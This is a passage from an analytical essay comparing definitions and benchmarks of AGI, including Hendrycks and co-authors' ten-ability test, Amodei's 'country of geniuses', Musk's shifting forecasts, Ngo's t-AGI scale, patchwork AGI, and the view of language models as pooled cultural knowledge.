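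Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test abstract reasoning. This is weak support because the score depends on how hard the puzzles are. Easier puzzles would have made 57% look realistic.

The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, shows the problem with both means. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories. His IQ stayed above average, and he could hold a conversation and solve puzzles, so a general intelligence score near zero would be absurd. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which a score of 90% would not reflect.

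Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the work. A translator of short letters doesn't need to remember last week's letters, so excellent language skills make up for forgetting them. Someone managing a house renovation has to remember what the plumber promised on Monday, and knowing more history won't make up for forgetting it. So the advice in *A Definition of AGI* to report all ten scores along with the total is better than reporting either average alone.

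### Would a well-educated adult score 100%?

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. Such a person is much rarer than the well-educated adult in their one-sentence definition.

We can estimate how much rarer from the pass marks. Ten speed tests and six fluency tests (quickly producing words, ideas or drawings) are worth one point each, and passing one requires performing as well as an average or typical well-educated adult. If half of such adults pass each test, the group averages 8 of the 16 points, however closely the abilities are related. If well-educated adults score like the general population on Raven's puzzles, half get no points for each version, 40% get one and 10% get two. Their average is then 0.6 points per version, or 1.2 out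 of 4 across the two versions.

Even with full marks for everything else, these adults would average about 89% (100 − 8 − 2.8). They would probably do somewhat better than the general population on the puzzles. But full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry, undergraduate probability and multivariate calculus, which many graduates never learned or have forgotten. An ordinary graduate would probably score well below 89% and so would not qualify as a general intelligence.

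One point is for making short videos, such as a clip of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Nobody can do this without equipment. The paper acknowledges that people often need tools to express a complicated mental image, but includes the task because it describes turning ideas into new images as an important part of general intelligence today.

The scoring also treats the senses as part of intelligence. A blind professor would lose all 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the puzzles shown as pictures, so she could score at most 84%. It would be strange to conclude she is not generally intelligent. A person who speaks no English would lose points too, though Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

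The paper reports no human results for the full set of tests, so we don't know whether anyone could score 100%. A few people might, if they were quick, musical, good at mathematics and allowed video software. Unlike Hassabis's standard, nothing on the list requires genius, and many educated adults could pass any single item. Passing all of them is hard, as it is for a machine to beat the median on ten abilities at once. Researchers could find out how people score by giving the full set to a few hundred educated adults. If their median total were 80%, "matches a well-educated adult" would fit a machine with that score and a similarly even profile.

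### Objections to giving machines human tests

A test that measures one thing in people may measure something else in a machine. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's results on human tests as evidence of human-like traits. Psychologists design and calibrate such tests for a particular population, and nobody has shown that they work the same way outside it. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

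A high score on a working-memory test doesn't show that a language model has the ability the test measures in people. A tester might, for example, give the nonsense words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim" and ask for them in alphabetical order. A person who has heard the words has to hold them in mind while sorting them, but a language model still has them in its context window, much like a person with the list written in front of them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text.

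Developers can also prepare for a known test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that programmers can work out the general solution to a type of IQ puzzle and write it into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. The program's success at the puzzles then reflects the programmer's intelligence, not its own. Chollet would leave acquired knowledge out of tests of generality and measure how well a machine learns new skills.

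His advice would change the scores considerably. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are largely things people learn at school, and GPT-5 gets 29 of the 30 points for them. It gets only 28 of the other 70 points (40%), while GPT-4 gets 9 (13%). So if knowledge doesn't count, GPT-5 looks further from AGI, but its progress since GPT-4 looks faster.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of these objections. To catch models that were trained on the test questions, they advise testers to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones. They treat a pass on a published dataset as only part of the evidence that a model can do the task. They also accept that fluid reasoning, which strongly predicts human performance on other tests, may not do so for AI, so they give this ability the same weight as the other nine.

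Equal weights don't fully answer Sühr and colleagues' objection, though. Psychologists found these broad abilities by studying how people differ from one another. If machines differ in other ways, there may be no reason to divide their abilities into the same ten groups, whatever the weights. Someone deciding what to trust a machine with still needs a checklist of what educated people can do, and the list works for that purpose. It is much weaker as evidence about how the machine's mind is organized.

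*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for breadth because its areas come from an existing theory, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones in which its product does badly. It also criticizes the definition for leaving out autonomous action and not saying whether a machine need only perform when prompted. A system might answer every question correctly and still be unable to run a small business for a month. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. His examples of what AI still did badly in early 2026 include organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine when a customer is trying to cheat it.

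### Human-level AI and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish human-level AI, which their score measures, from "economy-level AI". An economy has electricians, patent lawyers and anesthetists, but a well-educated adult usually can't do any of these jobs. A machine could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do most specialized paid work. They also reject OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit threshold for AGI, because the iPhone met it without being AGI.

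"A Definition of AGI" gives separate names to two kinds of AI that might change the economy more than AGI would. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing much more advanced systems. The automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 would not qualify, since people would still supervise it. "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. This is a higher standard than OpenAI's charter sets, which covers only "most" valuable work and doesn't mention cost. Replacement AI would also need capable robots to do physical tasks, while a machine can score 100% on the AGI tests without a body.

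These systems might not be developed in order of difficulty. A Recursive AI could come before AGI, because a system might be able to design better AI but lack an ability that AGI requires, such as telling which of two notes is higher. The first AGI might know no more about AI research than a history graduate does, but it could store new memories, so its owners could try to train it for specialized work, as they could with Altman's median coworker.

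The paper also defines "Pandemic AI", which could design and produce a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or banks. An AI could do either without being able to hear, draw or remember past conversations, so a government that waited for a high AGI score before preparing for these dangers could be too late.

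## Goals above one person: a country of geniuses and all humans combined

The Center for AI Safety's definition leaves out the combined knowledge and skills of educated people. Several technology company leaders have made that combined ability, or something close to it, their standard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a data center that works like a nation of Nobel laureates. Elon Musk and Masayoshi Son have forecast machines that exceed all living people combined.

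### A country of geniuses

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what he calls "powerful AI". He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. A powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do anything a person can do at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
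- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at about 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people would.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

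A single copy would already beat the composite expert in most fields. Amodei's reference to the Nobel Prize is loose, since programming, mathematics and engineering have no Nobel Prize, and the prize rewards a particular discovery rather than general cleverness. He evidently means people of that standing. Nobody has measured a baseline for such people, and it would be hard to persuade enough of them to take a test.

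### How one model becomes a million workers

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and the developer can then use the same chips to run many copies of it. For a rough estimate, suppose a model trains on 30 trillion words in 100 days, or about 3.5 million words a second. Producing a word takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the chips could produce about 10.4 million words a second. Amodei estimates that AI systems write a page in about 20 seconds, or 25 words a second if a page has 500 words. At that speed, the chips could run about 417,000 copies at once.

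The real number would be lower, because producing text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. But Amodei had in mind the larger clusters that he expected companies to have by about 2027.

The copies also don't need to sleep. A million of them, working ten times as fast as people for 168 hours a week, would get through as many hours of work as 42 million people with 40-hour jobs.

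But they would be less varied than 42 million people. If three doctors each diagnose 70% of patients correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. Three copies that make the same mistakes will still be right only 70% of the time. Amodei suggests adapting groups of copies to particular tasks, which would make them differ somewhat. Copies may also share what they learn more directly than people can.

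### What the geniuses would have to wait for

Amodei rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within days. He compares extra intelligence to extra pilots in an air force that has run out of planes, and lists five things that could be in short supply or stand in the way:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
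2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
5. Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, of which four go into thinking and six into experiments and trials. If a machine does the thinking k times as fast, the total in years is

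T = 6 + 4/k.

The drug takes 6.4 years with k = 10 and 6.04 years with k = 100, so the second tenfold increase in speed saves about four months.

Better thinking might also shorten the other six years. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, such as by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He also argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that talented researchers could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

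Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold acceleration is only the low end of the speed advantage he gives a single copy. Even on his optimistic account, millions of fast copies don't make research millions of times faster. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, expects slower progress because human imperfections and existing institutions are "more binding" than he thinks. This disagreement is about hospitals, courts and regulators, and a more intelligent machine would not settle it.

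### From an essay to a security warning

Anthropic soon used the idea in its advice to governments. After an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Amodei wrote that the country of geniuses might appear by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly appear by 2030. The next month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners. That standard is slightly easier to meet than the essay's "smarter than".

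In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his original definition, this time as the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he called such a country possibly the most serious national security threat in a century.

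Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that we would face it within a year or two, leaving out the longer timeline.

The image of a country suits a warning to governments. A defense minister who learns of 50 million hostile geniuses will ask what they can do and who commands them, not whether they are truly intelligent. But the population of Amodei's country would equal only about 0.6% of the world's, even though each of its citizens would outdo any living person.

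### Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gives separate dates for AI that exceeds any one human and AI that exceeds all humans combined.

| When he made the forecast | Any one human | All humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | About 2029 |
| October 2024 | Late 2025 to late 2026 | About three years after that |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
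| July 2026 | No date | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, for anything digital | No date |

The first forecast comes from a post quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*, and the second from an interview reported by Fortune (2024). *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Musk spoke at a summit in Riyadh in October 2024. The January dates are from a World Economic Forum transcript of his talk in Davos. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) reports that he gave the July forecast to The Economist. He posted the last forecast online.

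The earliest deadlines for exceeding any one human passed at the end of 2025, and Musk was still predicting it a few weeks later. The range he gave in Riyadh ends this October. None of his dates for exceeding all humans combined has passed.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says Musk quietly moved the date back instead of admitting that his first forecast had failed. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each of two forecasts and got no reply. Musk put the later threshold five years away in April 2024, and 27 months later he still put it about five years away.

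The first column of the table also mixes standards. In April 2024, Musk said AGI would come "next year, within two years" if it means AI "smarter than the smartest human" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). In Riyadh he described AI that can do anything a human can do, and in August 2026 he limited this to work that doesn't involve moving physical objects. These are different achievements, because the smartest human can't do everything that other people can do.

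Musk had a financial interest in these forecasts. When he spoke in Riyadh, xAI was reportedly looking for investors at a valuation of about $40 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI attracts money partly because its promises are too vague and distant for anyone to check. This argument fits the second threshold better than the first, which has a deadline every year or two. But Musk also said in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad, which suggests he wasn't only trying to attract investors.

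### Son's multiples and Kurzweil's billion

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, set an even higher standard. At SoftBank's corporate conference in October 2023, he said AGI would arrive within ten years and would be ten times as intelligent as all humans combined. By SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, he was using "AGI" for a machine up to ten times as smart as a human and "artificial superintelligence" for one 10,000 times as smart.

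Son can't have intended these multiples as measurements. If each of the world's 8 billion people counts as one unit of intelligence, his AGI of 2023 would have 80 billion units, his AGI of 2024 would have 10, and his superintelligence would have 10,000. The 2023 AGI would therefore be 8 million times as intelligent as the later superintelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will match any person by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also compared machines with all humans combined by adding up the computing power of human brains. He estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounded the population up to 10¹⁰, which makes 10²⁶ for humanity. He expected the computing power produced each year to reach roughly this level in the early 2030s. By 2045, in his forecast, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world then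 spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains in 2005.

Computing power alone doesn't give a machine human abilities. Since 2022, the fastest supercomputers have performed 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which equals the computing power of 100 human brains on Kurzweil's estimate. Scientists use them to model the climate and nuclear explosions, but they can't hold a conversation without suitable software.

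In the April 2024 passage Marcus quotes, Musk also expected the total "sentient compute" of AI to exceed that of all humans in five years, and said the hardware was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. Going from one human equivalent to 8 billion takes 9.9 tenfold increases, or more than seven years at nine months each. Starting from a million copies, it takes 3.9 increases, or about 35 months, close to the three years Musk allowed in Riyadh. He didn't publish this calculation, but his short gap between the two thresholds makes more sense if many copies are already running when AI passes the first.

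If total computing power matters most, a developer can get ahead by building more data centers. In Davos, Musk called electricity the limiting factor and said SpaceX would launch solar-powered AI satellites within a few years. A developer with Hassabis's goal of an artificial Einstein would spend more of its money looking for new learning methods.

### Does intelligence add up?

It isn't obvious that intelligence adds up like length rather than temperature. Two one-meter planks laid end to end make two meters, but two cups of water at 50 degrees poured together don't make water at 100 degrees.

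Notes from the Circus, an online essay, applies psychologist Joel Michell's argument that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, and that psychologists have never shown this for intelligence. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. The scale has no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and two people with IQs of 100 don't have 200 between them. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness in a similar way. Diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, while corundum is one step above topaz and only about twice as hard.

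People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't prove that intelligence is a single quantity. The same pattern would appear if separate abilities helped one another develop.

In 2007, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Their score combines an agent's expected performance in every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. But how simple an environment is depends on the computer chosen to describe it. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that choosing a different computer can completely change how agents rank, and can even put an agent that does nothing near the top. This is an extreme case of Majumdar's objection about task weights.

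After Musk's Economist interview, two experts told the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI that they also doubted anyone could measure the sum of human intelligence. Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant, would limit the forecast to systems that beat almost any individual on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, which he thinks quite possible by the early 2030s. Sergey Karelov, an AI researcher, called Musk's phrase a media formula but thought people understood well enough that it means AI will do things nobody on Earth can do, alone or together.

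Karelov's version is more useful because it doesn't require adding anything up. It also fits Musk's own comparison with chimpanzees, who he thinks could hardly stay in charge of people. All the chimpanzees in the world couldn't draft a contract, even if there were ten times as many. But doing one thing that all humans combined can't do wouldn't be enough for general intelligence. Stockfish would probably beat all of humanity at chess if people had to play without computers, but it can't do anything else.

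### Ngo's scale of people and time

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a more exact scale for this comparison in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI recognizes objects in pictures, a one-minute AGI answers questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI does most of the tasks in office jobs. The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo allows the machine unlimited time and any number of copies, because he expects that a machine able to do a task at all will usually do it cheaply.

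For superhuman systems, Ngo adds a number of people, n. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t. In the next table, a working year has 2,000 hours. The first three examples are Ngo's, and the others are invented.

| People and time | Person-hours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 1 hour | 1 | Diagnose a patient |
| 1 person, 1 day | 8 | Review a scientific paper |
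| 1 person, 1 month | 170 | Write a large computer program |
| 1 person, 1 year | 2,000 | Write a history of a small country |
| 2,000 people, 1 hour | 2,000 | Search satellite pictures for a missing boat |
| 10,000 people, 1 year | 20 million | Do a year's work on a new airliner |
| 8 billion people, 1 year | 16 trillion | Anything humanity could do in a year |

Ngo usually has the last row in mind when he thinks of superintelligence. The standard rises quickly even for small groups, because a machine that beats "any group" must beat the best one. In the earlier table of five people and five tests, Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Elif could form a group and give each test to whoever is best at it. A machine would then have to beat the composite expert's 94.

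Ngo thought in 2023 that existing systems were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs, and that one-hour AGI was a couple of years away. Measurements of AI agents aren't positions on this scale, though people sometimes read them that way. Amodei, for example, cites a finding by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. METR's figure comes mainly from software tasks and requires success only half the time, whereas a four-hour AGI would have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks.

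Two tasks that take a person equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. A commenter on Ngo's post had helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and said he had spent a month or two working out concepts that didn't exist anywhere on the internet. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but he expected AI to become capable of that much sooner. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

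The scale needs almost no single-person tasks longer than a year, because Ngo thinks longer projects can almost always be divided into shorter ones. He includes even the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. We can see how to divide the proof now that it has been written, but finding the right steps may have been most of the work. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes a person more than a year. If a machine could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new one, people would still be needed for new jobs.

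### Why person-hours don't simply add up

Two rows in the table each involve 2,000 person-hours. Two thousand people with an hour each can search 2,000 pictures while the boat's crew is still alive, but one person would take a year. One person working for a year would do better on the history book, because two thousand people with an hour each would produce 2,000 unconnected paragraphs, most of them about the same famous battle. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, made the same point in 1975 when he wrote that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

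Cooperation also takes time. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion. Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. The hours left for the task itself are

n × (40 − (n − 1)/2).

Ten people have 355 hours a week left for work after talking to each other, and 20 have 610. The total peaks at 820 hours with 40 or 41 people and then falls. A team of 60 has only 630 hours, and a team of 81 has none because its members spend all their time talking.

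Organizations avoid this by having most people report to only one manager. If each manager had eight subordinates, an organization of 8 billion people would need about 11 levels, and managers would summarize each message from the bottom many times before it reached the top.

Division of labor, by contrast, can make a group far more productive than its members would be separately. In 1776, Adam Smith described a small pin factory where ten workers divided up the steps and together made about 48,000 pins a day. He estimated that each would have made fewer than 20 working alone, so dividing the work multiplied each worker's output at least 240 times.

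A group may do much more than the sum of its members or much less, depending on the task and how the group is organized. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on their moves in an online chess match against Garry Kasparov, and he won. The group would probably have done better if its strongest player had chosen every move. Beating "any group" is therefore harder for a machine if the people can organize themselves as well as possible than if they act as real crowds do. Ngo's scale doesn't specify which kind of group it means, and neither do OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence "relative to people".

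### Collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a system could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than people, somewhat as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields.

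Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion were a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them at once. He expected a collective to do best at problems that split into parts people can solve in parallel and check separately. MegaEarth would find missing boats very quickly, for example, but a good history book might still take years to write.

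Amodei's country combines all three, with millions of copies that are each faster and smarter than a person. This makes it a stronger idea than MegaEarth, but a harder one to test. If it cured a disease, we couldn't easily tell whether the cure came from one brilliant copy or from a million copies trying different molecules. The difference matters to a hospital that could afford to run only one copy.

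### Patchwork AGI

A collective might also become general even if none of its members is. Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do, and suggest it may first appear as a network of AI agents, none of which could do all those tasks alone.

They give the example of a report on a company's finances:

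1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

No single agent could have written the report. The network's ability depends partly on how well Agent A matches tasks to the other agents' strengths. In the table of five people, sending each test to the best person gives a mean of 94, while choosing people at random gives 52.4. If A chose correctly nine times out of ten and at random otherwise, the mean would be about 90. Mistakes can also accumulate. If four successive steps each succeed 90% of the time and nobody catches an error, only 66% of the reports will be right.

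While Amodei imagines one model good enough to replace a country, Tomašev and colleagues imagine many models that together can do what one ordinary person can. They think this is likely, partly because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so companies will buy cheaper specialized agents and connect them. How fast this happens depends on the cost of connecting the agents, which common communication standards are meant to reduce.

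AI agents have some advantages over a human organization. They exchange information quickly, may be copies of the same model with the same aims, and many of them can report directly to one coordinator. By Amodei's estimate, an AI system reads a page in a couple of seconds, or about 900,000 words an hour, so it could read a 100-word report from each of 9,000 agents every hour. At that rate, a million agents would need only two levels of management, compared with seven if each manager had eight subordinates. However, coordinators reading that many reports would have no time for anything else.

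One objection is that a collection of narrow programs isn't general, however large it gets. Expert systems like MYCIN couldn't have asked one another for help with an unfamiliar problem. Agents built on language models are better able to do this because they share much everyday knowledge and can explain a task to one another in ordinary language. Researchers would still need to test whether these agents can handle a task nobody planned for.

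The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, because a company whose staff use AI can already do whatever its staff can. They would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work.

It may be hard to notice when a patchwork of agents becomes general. A developer can test its own model before release, but the agents in a network may belong to hundreds of companies, and one better coordinator could suddenly make them all more useful. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in a wide range of subjects that no member can solve alone. They also propose watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Neither sign would show up if a company tested only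 its own agent.

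## Language models as pooled human knowledge, and the learner as a rival goal

A single language model already combines the knowledge of many people, because it learns from what millions of them have written, whereas a country of geniuses or a network of agents combines many machines.

### How one model learns from millions of writers

A developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training repeats three steps:

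1. The network receives a passage from a book, a website or a piece of computer code.
2. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next.
3. The training software looks up the word that did come next and changes the weights slightly, so that the network would have given this word a higher probability.

A training passage from a nurses' forum might begin "Don't take tetracycline with". A network with no medical knowledge spreads its probabilities for the next word over thousands of options. After training on enough texts about this antibiotic, it gives a high probability to "milk", which interferes with the drug. The next passage may come from a Korean statute and the one after that from a plumbing manual. All three change the same weights, so a single network learns from texts that few people ever read all of.

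A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. A model trained on 30 trillion words, as in the earlier estimate for Amodei's data center, processes more than 11,000 times as many.

A language model with a trillion weights, trained on 30 trillion words, can't memorize them all. It mostly retains patterns that recur and loses details that appeared once. This is one reason a model may describe the French Revolution accurately but invent a village mayor's birthday.

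The pool also leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. The five colleagues in the earlier example know 340 facts between them. Suppose each of them never wrote down 20 of the 60 facts that only she knows. A model that learned everything they wrote down would have 40 + 5 × 40 = 240 facts. That is more than twice what any one of them knows, but the missing 100 may include useful ones, such as which customer always pays late.

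Pooling knowledge can produce a new idea when two facts are related but nobody has read both. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers said fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others said that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, who have poor circulation in their fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He found no paper that connected the two findings. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A language model trained on both sets of papers has both facts, though it may not connect them until someone asks the right question.

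### Why brains can't pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that machines can share knowledge in a way people cannot. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network on different computers. Each copy processes different data and calculates how it would change its weights. All the copies then adopt the average change.

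A single weight starts at 0.50 in four copies of a model, and training each copy on separate data gives changes of +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all four, and each copy has learned a little from the other three copies' data. Developers train large models in much this way, which lets them process trillions of words in a few months.

Averaging works because a particular weight does the same job in every copy. Ana's brain has no connection that corresponds exactly to a particular connection in Ben's, so averaging the two would make no sense even if it were possible. To share what she knows, Ana has to put it into words, and Ben has to practice until he can give similar answers. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge depends on particular hardware and is lost when that hardware dies.

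*Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a page of quotations from CEOInterviews, quotes him as saying that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so conveying a trillion bits aloud would take roughly 800 years. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits are tiny adjustments that carry no fact by themselves.

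According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said in a 2025 lecture that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that AI models may hold more knowledge than 100,000 people combined. Neither figure is a measurement, and the two may be compatible because people's knowledge overlaps so much. Five colleagues together knew only 3.4 times as much as one, and 100,000 people may know only a few thousand times as much as one.

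### Libraries, markets and language models

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans agree that large models pool human knowledge but deny that this makes them anything like a very knowledgeable person (*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, *Science*, 2025). Farrell is a political scientist, Gopnik a psychologist who denies that general intelligence exists, Shalizi a statistician and Evans a sociologist.

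They start from the fact that people depend on learning from one another. Writing, print and internet search are cultural technologies, which let people use information others have gathered. In a post about the article, Shalizi (2025) says a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

Markets and bureaucracies are social technologies that compress a complicated situation into something people can act on. If frost destroys half of Brazil's coffee, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo orders less without hearing about the frost. The price leaves out nearly everything about the harvest but still helps coordinate people who will never meet.

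Farrell and colleagues think large models give people access to what others have written, as a library does, and also condense and reorganize it, as a market does with information about coffee. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes this as a social relation between users and the people who wrote the training texts, which is hidden because users see only the machine.

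Farrell and colleagues describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do all this one day, since brains do. But they wrote in March 2025 that such systems were still very far from human abilities and that making large models larger would not turn them into agents.

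If this view is right, most of the comparisons in the earlier sections are mistaken when applied to language models. A model that can answer more questions than any person would be a better library, and we don't judge libraries by whether they have reached the level of a median adult or a Nobel Prize winner.

### Is intelligence a property of one person?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, criticize the human side of the comparison. They draw on research that treats intelligence as social and political to argue that calling behavior intelligent always involves judging which behavior is desirable. Standardized tests also examine people outside their usual surroundings. Disability advocates object to this because someone who does badly alone at a desk may do well with familiar people and tools.

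Even Einstein, the usual example of a lone genius, needed other people's knowledge. He could not work out general relativity until his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, introduced him to a geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. Farrell and Shalizi use the economic historian Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what societies can do when markets, governments and other institutions coordinate what their members know.

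The standard of "one well-educated adult" is less individual than it seems, because the adult's score in mathematics depends on teachers, textbooks and several thousand years of work by mathematicians. A developer who compares a model with such a person is comparing two products of accumulated culture.

Comparisons between individuals are still useful. A hospital that hires Chloe gets her skill in diagnosis, wherever she learned it, and wouldn't get it by hiring David, who grew up in the same culture. The criticism works better as advice about testing. Researchers could let both the person and the machine use their usual tools and colleagues, then measure what each adds to the team.

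Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and calls it a category mistake to attribute general intelligence to a language model. He argues that people decide whether an answer is correct and bear responsibility for using it, while the model commits itself to nothing. He says this is true no matter how capable the model is, because accountability is a position within a human practice and no behavior can demonstrate it. His argument may be a good reason to hold a hospital responsible for its software's mistakes, but it won't help the hospital decide whether the software diagnoses patients better than its doctors do, because no performance could meet his standard.

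### When a machine solves a new problem

The best reply to Farrell and colleagues is that some AI systems now do things no library or market does by itself. An AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. This involves perceiving a changing situation and revising a plan, at least within a computer. OpenAI's automated "research intern" can carry out a research task, though people still choose its priorities. It therefore has the first abilities on Farrell and colleagues' list to some degree, but much less of the last, setting new goals.

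If OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics is correct, it can't have come from the model's training text, because nobody had written one before.

Defenders of the cultural view could say that the model recombined techniques that mathematicians had already published. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to reveal patterns that no individual has noticed, much as Swanson did with fish oil. But mathematicians also build proofs largely from earlier techniques, and we say they solved the problem. If every new result counts as a rearrangement of old ones, no discovery by a machine could be evidence against the cultural view.

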